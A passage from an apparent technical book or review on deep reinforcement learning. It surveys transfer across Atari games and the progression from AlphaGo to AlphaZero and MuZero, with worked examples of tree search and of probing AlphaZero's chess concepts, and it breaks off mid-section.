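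The Atari experiment measured how well an agent kept its old skills but didn't test whether they made the next game easier to learn.

### One network for many games

A third approach is to train one network on many games together. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, first trained a separate DQN for each game, then trained a single "student" network to imitate these "teachers". While a teacher played, they recorded the screens and its Q-values, then turned the Q-values into probabilities:

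$$p_a = \frac{\exp(q_a/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(q_b/\tau)}$$

The student learns to produce the same probabilities. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly they favour the best action. If three actions have Q-values of 5.00, 4.98 and 4.90, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 35%, 34% and 31%, from which the student learns very little. At 0.01, the value Rusu and colleagues chose, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and almost zero. This sharpening matters because the choice of action in Atari games often depends on small differences in Q-value.

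On three games, the student averaged 116.9% of its teachers' scores, while a DQN trained directly on all three reached 83.5%. On ten games, a larger student averaged 89.3%, ranging from 31.8% in Space Invaders to 154.7% in Seaquest. In preliminary tests, a DQN trained directly on the ten games did no better than chance on most of them.

When a student outscored its teacher, the improvement apparently came from distillation itself rather than from learning several games together. In Q\*bert, a student that learned three games reached 150.1% of its teacher's score, while one that learned only Q\*bert reached 155.0%. Small single-game students, each with about 428,000 weights, averaged 108.3% of their teachers' scores on the same ten games. Ten of them together would have about 4.3 million weights, fewer than the shared student's 6.8 million, and would play better. There is no sign that the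 ten skills in the shared network helped one another.

IMPALA, a DeepMind agent from 2018, made it practical to learn dozens of tasks at once without teachers. Many copies of the agent play in parallel and send their experience to a central learner, which updates the network. The learner's policy has changed slightly by the time the experience arrives, so a correction called V-trace gives less weight to actions that the current policy is less likely to choose than the copy was. If a copy chose an action with probability 0.4 and the current policy gives it 0.2, the weight is 0.5.

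The abstract of *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) mentions both Atari and a set of 3D tasks, and reports "positive transfer between tasks". The evidence for that transfer comes from the 3D tasks, which are 30 first-person tasks in DeepMind Lab, such as finding objects in a maze, following written instructions and playing laser tag. One network trained on all 30 averaged 49.4% of the human level, with the score on each task capped at 100%. Separate networks for each task averaged 44.5%.

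Part of this gap arose because the shared network adjusted its settings during training and the separate networks did not. Without this advantage, the shared network scored 46.5%, only 2 points ahead. The shared network also did not do better on every task, scoring higher than the separate networks on 19 and lower on eight. The score for selecting an object from a description rose from 324.6 to 593.1, but the score on one large outdoor map fell from 34.7 to 12.2.

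On Atari, the shared network did much worse than networks of the same type that each learned one game. It averaged 176.9% of the human level over 57 games, while the separate networks averaged 957.6%. In Breakout, it scored 36 points and the separate network scored 787. The shared network did much better in a few games. It scored 21 in Freeway and 971 in the racing game Enduro, and the separate networks scored zero in both. Practice at other games may have helped it find its first rewards in these two, but its better tuning could also explain the difference.

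Training one network on many Atari games is hard partly because the games give rewards on very different scales. A game with large or frequent rewards produces larger errors, and so larger updates, which makes the network learn that game at the expense of others. Clipping rewards, as DQN did, doesn't solve this because one game may still give rewards a hundred times as often as another.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, tackled this by measuring each game's returns on its own scale. PopArt is a development of the rescaling that had raised a DQN variant's score in Centipede. For each game, it keeps a running estimate of the average return, $\mu$, and of the spread, $\sigma$. The network learns a normalised value $n(s)$, and the actual value estimate is:

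$$v(s) = \sigma \, n(s) + \mu$$

Training uses the normalised return $(G - \mu)/\sigma$, so an unusually good result has a similar effect in every game. But $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change as the agent improves, which would also change all its value estimates. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights $w$ and bias $b$ at the same moment:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

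Suppose $\mu$ is 50, $\sigma$ is 10 and the network's normalised value is 1, so the estimate is 60. If $\mu$ rises to 60 and $\sigma$ to 20, the adjusted layer outputs 0 instead of 1, and the estimate is still 60.

With PopArt, IMPALA's median score over the 57 games rose from 59.7% of the human level to 110.7%. When Hessel and colleagues removed reward clipping, ordinary IMPALA fell to 0.3%, but the PopArt version still reached 107.0%. A version with a separate value output for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the gain came from the rescaling. PopArt used each game's label only during training, so the network didn't need the label to play. Rescaling therefore reduced the interference between games, but these comparisons don't show that learning one game helped with another.

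### Games kept out of training

DeepMind's Gato was a much broader attempt at a shared network. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), it trained on 604 tasks and could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same weights. It learned by predicting outputs in recorded data, much as a language model learns from text, rather than by maximising a reward. The number of tasks is evidence of how many skills one network can hold, but testing whether those skills help with something new requires tasks held out of training.

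In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) at Google Research trained a network on recordings of DQN learning 41 Atari games, and held out Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner to test transfer. The recordings included DQN's poor early play as well as its better later play. For each situation, the network learned to predict the return that followed and the action that DQN took. When it plays, it samples a return from its predictions, strongly favouring high ones, then chooses an action that fits that return. This lets it imitate good play without anyone removing the bad play from the recordings. It reached 126% of the human level across the training games, although networks that specialised in one game still did better.

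Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on a million recorded steps from each held-out game. All the pretrained networks, including those that used other learning methods, beat one trained from scratch on the same recordings. The network trained from scratch used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adapts Q-learning to recorded data, so the fairest comparison is with the pretrained network that also used CQL. This is good evidence that training on other games can help when there is little data from the new one. But Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, and the recordings already contained rewarding play, so the networks didn't have to discover how to score.

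*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) found that earlier training helped even when the agent had to learn by playing. The network first learned from recordings of 40 games, then practised new modes of familiar games. It did significantly better than a network starting from scratch, and also beat a DQN trained on a single game with 16 times as much data.

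*On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents trained on ten Atari games and then fine-tuned on new ones did about as well as agents that started from scratch. The paper suggests that little of what an agent learns in one game may apply to others. The more successful experiments trained agents on about four times as many games and used recordings, so either difference could explain the better results. New modes of a training game are also much more similar to it than an entirely new game is.

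Taiga and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose closely related tasks in *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained IMPALA on several variants of the same Atari game, then fine-tuned it on variants it had never seen. With the total amount of training fixed, agents that had seen more variants generalised better. This advantage sometimes persisted after 200 million frames of fine-tuning. Larger networks were essential as the number of variants grew. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) also found that a large network trained on many tasks learned new ones with less practice than the same kind of network starting from scratch.

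### What the games had in common

Progressive networks keep their old columns intact, so researchers can measure which old features a new skill uses. Rusu and colleagues measured how much the new policy depended on each layer of each column. When they flipped Pong from left to right, the network reused its visual layers but had to relearn most of the layer that connects visual features to actions. When they zoomed in on the picture, it reused only the first visual layer. That layer relied on a single filter, which combined information from successive frames and could detect both the moving ball and the bat. In these versions of Pong, the network therefore reused its ability to detect objects and motion more than its strategy for playing.

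Different games have less in common. Pong and Breakout both involve hitting a ball with a bat, but the bat moves up and down in Pong and left and right in Breakout. In the ten-game distilled network, the outputs of the first layer formed separate clusters for each game, which suggests that even simple visual features were partly game-specific. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained the visual part of a network on eight Atari games together and found that, for three of them, this worked less well than training on that game alone. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that pre-training a network to learn about objects and how they change over time helped with unfamiliar games.

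A network can also learn features that work well for its own task but are hard to reuse. Sathish, Goyal and Diddigi (2025), in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer*, fed the features from DQN's last hidden layer into a much simpler learner for a related task. This learner, which computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of the features, performed poorly because DQN often gave different situations very similar features. Adding a penalty for this similarity during DQN's training made the features easier to reuse. The tests used small problems and MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, so they don't show that the method works between full Atari games.

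Negative transfer in the progressive networks was worst when the new column relied completely on the visual features of the old ones and learned none of its own. The best results came when the network combined old features with new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution that small changes to the weights can't improve. The features may also be just good enough for the agent to score with a poor strategy and so stop exploring before it finds a better one.

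## AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero: learned judgement joined to search

Most of the Atari agents choose each action directly from a network's output. In Go and chess, this approach falls well short of the best play because overlooking a single reply can lose the game. DeepMind's board-game programs therefore combine a network's quick judgement with a search through possible continuations. DeepMind published four such programs between 2016 and 2019: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each later program did without something that people had supplied to the one before it.

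### AlphaGo's two kinds of network

A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that used two neural networks to reduce the search. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network let the program evaluate a line of play without following it to the end.

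The policy network was trained first. It had 13 layers and learned to predict expert moves from 30 million positions in human games on an online Go server. It picked the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games, without using any search, against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

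The value network was harder to train. When it learned from human games, it memorised their results, and its squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so they contained much less information than the same number of positions from separate games. Silver and colleagues solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

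AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained to imitate human players than with the stronger copy that was trained further to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore used a network trained on human games to guide which moves the search explored, and a network trained on self-play to estimate who was ahead.

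### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move in the tree, the program stores the probability the policy network gave it (the prior, $P$), the number of times the search has tried it ($N$), and the average value of the positions it has led to ($Q$).

Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. There the policy network assigns a prior probability to each legal move, and the program estimates the position's value. The program then works back up the path, using the new estimate to update each move's visit count and average value. AlphaGo's estimate combined the value network's output with the result of a playout to the end of the game. A much simpler policy chose the playout moves, taking 2 microseconds per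 move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds. AlphaGo with both estimates won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one.

At each branch, the simulation follows the move with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts.

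Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations through a position with three candidate moves. A value of 1 means a certain win for the player to move, and −1 means a certain loss.

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.65 × 10/71 = 0.092 | 0.192 |
| B | 0.30 | 26 | 0.06 | 0.30 × 10/27 = 0.111 | 0.171 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 × 10/5 = 0.100 | 0.250 |

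The next simulation tries C, although the policy network gave it a probability of only 5%. If this leads to a position worth −0.35, C's average falls to (4 × 0.15 − 0.35)/5 = 0.05 and its total to about 0.134, so the search goes back to A. If C instead keeps leading to good positions, the search spends more of its time there. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, because a high average from four visits could easily be a fluke.

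### The match with Lee Sedol and move 37

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. The version that played Lee examined about 100,000 moves a second, according to Andy Okun's report from a 2017 Go summit in Wuzhen, China, while Deep Blue had examined about 100 million.

The best-known move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game. Professional commentators at first took it for a mistake, but Hassabis recounts that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, the policy network had put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

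AlphaGo's policy network put the probability that a human would play move 37 at about 0.0001. In the published design, the search used that network's probabilities as its priors. With the exploration constant $c$ set to 1, a prior of 0.0001 gives an untried move a bonus of only about 0.03, even after 100,000 simulations. Move 37 must therefore have won most of its visits through the values the search found for the positions that followed. Those values came partly from the value network, so the machine intuition people often see in the move did contribute, but by evaluating the resulting positions rather than the move itself.

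AlphaGo lost the fourth game after Lee Sedol played move 78, to which its policy network had assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000. The search uses these probabilities for the opponent's moves as well as its own, so it may spend too little time on a strong reply with a low probability.

Hassabis wrote in 2026 that move 37 was a glimpse of what AI could do, but that true invention would require an AI to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than find a new strategy within it.

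### AlphaGo Zero: turning search into training targets

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike AlphaGo, did not learn from human games. It started with random weights and learned only from self-play, without AlphaGo's hand-designed input features or quick playouts. A single network received the current and recent positions of the stones and produced a probability for every move ($p$) and a prediction of the result ($v$).

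AlphaGo Zero had no experts to imitate, so it learned to imitate its own search. In each position of a self-play game, it ran 1,600 simulations and recorded how often the search had tried each move. These proportions, written $\pi$, usually favoured better moves than the network had picked out by itself. At the end of the game it also recorded the winner, $z$, as 1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusted the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss:

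$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach the search's proportions. The third penalizes large weights, and the constant $k$ sets how strongly.

Suppose the search in the earlier example continues to 1,600 simulations, C keeps doing well, and the final visits are 300 for A, 100 for B and 1,200 for C. The targets are then about 19%, 6% and 75%, but the network predicted 65%, 30% and 5%. The second term of the loss is therefore 2.40, compared with 0.70 if the network matched the targets exactly. If the network valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Training reduces both errors, so the network immediately gives C a high probability when a similar position comes up.

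After this training, the network can produce in one pass part of what the search needed about 0.4 seconds and many evaluations to work out. The next search starts from these better priors and values, so it can look further along the important lines of play and produce better training targets. The rules of Go keep this process from reinforcing its own errors, because they determine who won each game. To keep finding new moves, AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the priors at the start of each search and, for the first 30 moves of a game, chose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them.

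After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips to its opponent's 48. The improvement came from changes to the network as well as from training without human games. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same data, a newer type of layer raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

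Two other comparisons isolate the effect of human data better. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. A longer-trained AlphaGo Zero also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method and network design but started from human games and kept the features and playouts from earlier versions. Human data gave a faster start, but evidently wasn't needed to reach the highest level.

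The same study includes the experiment that Simon's account of chess masters suggests, which is to switch off the search. The network alone simply played the move with the highest probability. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
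| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero was almost as strong as the program that had beaten a professional 5–0 using 176 graphics processors and a full search. This is strong evidence that the network had learned intuition in the sense used here. But search added 2,130 Elo points, so the network alone would almost never beat the complete program. AlphaGo Zero therefore depended on calculation much more than Simon's chess masters, who lost little strength without it.

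AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer new ones. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, long chains of forced captures that beginners learn in their first lessons. This is probably because a ladder's outcome can depend on a stone at the far side of the board, so ladders are hard to recognise from a local pattern, even though they are easy to explain in words.

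### AlphaZero: the same method for chess, shogi and Go

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some properties of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so the program turned every training position into eight. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and DeepMind had tuned the program's search settings for Go. These choices don't suit chess, where pawns move only forwards and many games are drawn.

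AlphaZero stopped using the board's symmetries and predicted the expected result, counting a draw as zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used the same type of network for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, though they acknowledged that it was a less natural fit for the first two. A Go stone follows the same rules everywhere on the board and interacts mainly with its neighbours, whereas a queen can cross the whole chessboard in one move. The settings were the same for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise and the learning rate schedule.

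Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) published the final results a year later in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, which, like Deep Blue, evaluated positions with a formula that people had designed. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 champion program. In Go it won 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps, so giving up the symmetries had not made it weaker.

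AlphaZero searched about 60,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. With a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so about one ten-thousandth as many positions, AlphaZero still won the match. This shows how selective a search can be when good learned judgement guides it. AlphaZero did not necessarily use less computation, though, because evaluating a position with a large neural network takes far more computation than applying Stockfish's formula. Both programs ran on 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also used four specialised AI chips.

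Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search works well with a neural network because the network is usually right but occasionally makes a large mistake. The search averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel out. Stockfish's search instead assumes that each player will choose the line with the best evaluation for them, so a single badly mistaken evaluation can determine the choice of move.

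AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and passed Stockfish after four. Training was this fast because 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games of self-play.

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong. The method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from random weights for each game, and one game's network could not take another game's positions as input. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares as input and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The Go network takes 17 grids of 19 by 19 points and has 362 possible moves. Someone had to write this encoding and program the rules for each new game before AlphaZero could begin to learn.

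### New chess rules, new networks

A clearer test of what carried over would keep the board and pieces the same and change only the rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine chess variants that change the rules in this way. One variant forbids castling, a move that brings the king to safety. In another, called Torpedo, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere. A third allows players to capture their own pieces.

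Tomašev and colleagues used the same settings for every variant but trained each network from scratch for a million steps. AlphaZero soon used the moves that the new rules allowed. In the variant where pawns can move sideways, sideways pawn moves made up 11.4% of all moves. At one second per move, White scored 51.8% in ordinary chess and 56.8% in Torpedo, counting a draw as half a win. Tomašev and colleagues could not measure AlphaZero's strength against established programs because none played these variants. They relied instead on Kramnik's assessment of its games and on the assumption that small rule changes would not affect how well it learned.

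This is good evidence that the method works on new rules without retuning, but it reveals little about whether learned skill transfers. A human grandmaster would bring most of what they know about chess to a game without castling. The study didn't test whether AlphaZero's chess network could do the same, since none of the variants' networks started from its weights. Some of its judgement would have needed to change. In ordinary chess, the network's priors, which Tomašev and colleagues compare to a "first glance" at the board, strongly favour an opening called the Berlin Defence. White's main reply is to castle, so the line disappears without castling, and the network trained on that variant has no comparable favourite. The relative values of the pieces also differ between variants.

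### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used a perfect simulator of chess to work out what the board would look like after each move, so it didn't have to learn the rules. Many real problems have no such simulator. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a world model that the agent learns for itself.

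MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns what the agent observes, such as a Go board or the last few Atari screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search can look ahead through a sequence of actions by applying the second part repeatedly, without running the game itself.

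To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds in the next five actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted move probabilities with those from its search, and the predicted value with a target based on later results. The hidden state doesn't have to look like the board or the screen, so the model can ignore details that don't affect these predictions, such as a decorative background. Another agent, Dreamer, does learn to reconstruct what it sees.

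MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, although it used a smaller network for each position. Its learned model also remained reliable in searches much longer than those used in training. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but when Schrittwieser and colleagues allowed 10 seconds, it still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the real rules.

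The same algorithm, MuZero, set a record on the 57 Atari games. Its median score was 2,041% of the human level and its mean was 4,999%, compared with 1,921% and 4,025% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which learned without a model. MuZero also used about half as many frames, 20 billion instead of 37.5 billion. Another version reran the search on recordings of its earlier play, using its latest network, which produced better training targets without more play. With 200 million frames, it reached a median of 731%, compared with 192% for IMPALA with the same number.

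Searching during play helped much less on Atari than in Go. More than about 100 simulations brought no further improvement, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which means simply following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training, the network had absorbed the benefits of search. Their experiment on Ms. Pac-Man supports this. When they trained the same network with Q-learning and no search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. On Atari, search apparently helped more during training than during play.

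MuZero no longer needed access to a game's rules while it planned, but its training still relied on them. During self-play, a real Go or chess program carried out the moves and determined the winner, just as the Atari console still ran its games. MuZero also learned each game separately, so its chess network contained nothing learned from Go or Pac-Man.

### How much people still built in

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, disputed DeepMind's claim that these programs learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) pointed out that DeepMind's programmers had built in the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. They had also chosen convolutional layers and had the programs use symmetries in Go but not in chess. By this standard DQN was closer to a blank slate, since it had no tree search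 and nobody gave it the rules. Marcus concluded that AlphaGo's success showed the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with".

| Supplied by people | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human game records | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hand-designed Go features | Yes | No | No | No |
| Board symmetries | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rules for use in the search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
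| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first reply is that DeepMind disclosed this. The AlphaGo Zero paper lists the rules, scoring system, grid and symmetries as knowledge the program used, and its abstract says the program had no domain knowledge "beyond game rules". To this extent, the dispute is about whether "*tabula rasa*" is a fair name for such a system, and Marcus is right that, taken literally, it isn't.

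He also predicted that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. Less than two years later, MuZero handled both with less knowledge of each game than AlphaZero needed. This counts against the view that planning in a board game requires built-in rules. But MuZero kept the tree search and added a structure for learning a model, so he was at least partly right about the machinery. AlphaGo Zero's 2,130-point gain from search also supports his view that tree search was essential in Go.

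How far this reduction can go remains unclear. In a 2017 debate, Marcus proposed ten things that an AI system might need from the start, including representations of objects and of cause and effect. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that none of them had to be innate. The board-game programs can't settle the question, because each included a search procedure people had designed for problems of this kind.

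Marcus's objection about transfer has held up better than his prediction. He saw no evidence that these programs could use what they had learned in one game to play another, and he suspected that they might have to start again if the board changed size or the goal became to lose. A person who knows Go can attempt either immediately. AlphaZero and MuZero both trained a separate network for each game, so neither provides evidence against his objection.

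### DeepMind's account of the legacy

Hassabis published a retrospective on AlphaGo's tenth anniversary, in March 2026. It gives the company's own view, and some of the connections it draws between AlphaGo and later work are stronger than others. The closest is to AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search methods to prove mathematical statements in a formal language that a computer can check step by step. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like a board game, formal mathematics has fixed rules that determine whether an attempt has succeeded.

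Other systems are less closely connected to AlphaGo. AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs much as AlphaGo searched for better moves. Hassabis describes the method behind Gemini's gold-medal result at the 2025 Olympiad only as "inspired by AlphaGo". He also presents AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins, as a consequence of the AlphaGo match, but he names no algorithm that it shares with AlphaGo.

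All of this reuses methods and ideas, not anything AlphaGo's networks had learned about Go. It also reverses one of the steps that led from AlphaGo to MuZero, the removal of human examples. AlphaGo Zero learned without them, but AlphaProof and Gemini depend on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

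## What AlphaZero's networks have learned, and where their judgement fails

With its search switched off, AlphaGo Zero's network still played almost as well as a program that had beaten a professional. This shows that the network's judgement was good, but not how it judged positions. It might have rediscovered the ideas that human players use or found different ones, and it might even have learned to calculate a few moves ahead without being programmed to. To find out, researchers have looked inside networks of this kind, mostly in chess, where they can compare what they find with centuries of human theory. Others have trained opponents to find positions that such networks misjudge.

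### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero's layers

AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers. For each position, every layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to test whether these numbers carry information about familiar chess concepts. A linear probe is a small model that predicts a concept from the activations of one layer:

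$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the activations. Training sets the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ but leaves AlphaZero's network unchanged. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept itself, even if the network doesn't represent it.

McGrath and colleagues needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. They took some from the evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish 8, such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 others, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested them on other positions. For concepts with a numerical value, the measure of accuracy was:

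$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

In this formula, $c$ is the true value of the concept, $g$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average true value. Suppose the true values in three positions are 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the average every time would give a total of 8, so $r^2$ is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

A probe can detect some concepts directly from the arrangement of the pieces, without using the network's computation. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, these probes scored poorly while probes of the trained network scored well, so training had evidently led the network to compute something related to the concept.

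The results are surprisingly good for a program trained without human games. In a longer preliminary version, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an $r^2$ above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. They also detected whether a player was in check, could take the queen or faced checkmate on the next move. They did badly on some concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

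Most concepts became readable at about the same time. Accuracy stayed low for many of them until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose sharply. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value for a position from a handful of Stockfish's concepts. Material (the pieces each side has) mattered first, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the network's implied piece values had come close to those beginners learn.

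Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached a similar view before seeing these measurements, just by comparing games played by versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. The 32,000-step version won only one game in 100 against the version from 64,000, and Kramnik thought its main weakness was judging when a king was in danger.

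AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from people's. In the earliest recorded games, nearly everyone began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and first moves became more varied over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. Its final preferences also depended on chance. In two of four training runs, the network gave the Berlin Defence a probability of about 90%. In the other two, it gave the defence less than 8% and strongly preferred another reply. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good, so a strong preference in the network is not always evidence that the alternative is worse.

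### What a probe cannot prove

An accurate probe shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it. For example, probes could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns the combination of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers. But this measure contributed almost nothing to predictions of the value AlphaZero assigned to a position.

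The probe may also have found something that only tends to accompany the concept. For example, a network might respond to exposed queens, and a probe could use that response to predict whether a queen can be captured. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because exposed queens can usually be captured there too.

The usual remedy is to change one concept in the input and see how the output changes, but this is difficult in chess. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety would put the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Altering the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce, so its behaviour may not reflect how it handles real positions.

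A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. The training method penalised probes for using many activations, so a probe may miss information that the network spreads across the whole board. This could explain some of the poor results for pawns, which usually outnumber every other type of piece.

In AlphaZero, Stockfish's measure of threats was easiest to read from an early layer and became much harder to read in later ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another strong chess network. Probes identified concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The later layers may use these concepts to compute something else and then discard them, or encode them in a form that a simple probe can't read. In either case, human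 concepts describe the early stages of the network's judgement better than the final ones.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

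They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This made it more likely that the ideas they found were ones AlphaZero had learned late in training. In each position, AlphaZero's search supplied a best line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues then looked for a vector $v$, a list of weights for the activations in one layer, that gives the best line a higher score:

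$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{best}} \ge v \cdot z_t^{\text{worse}} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

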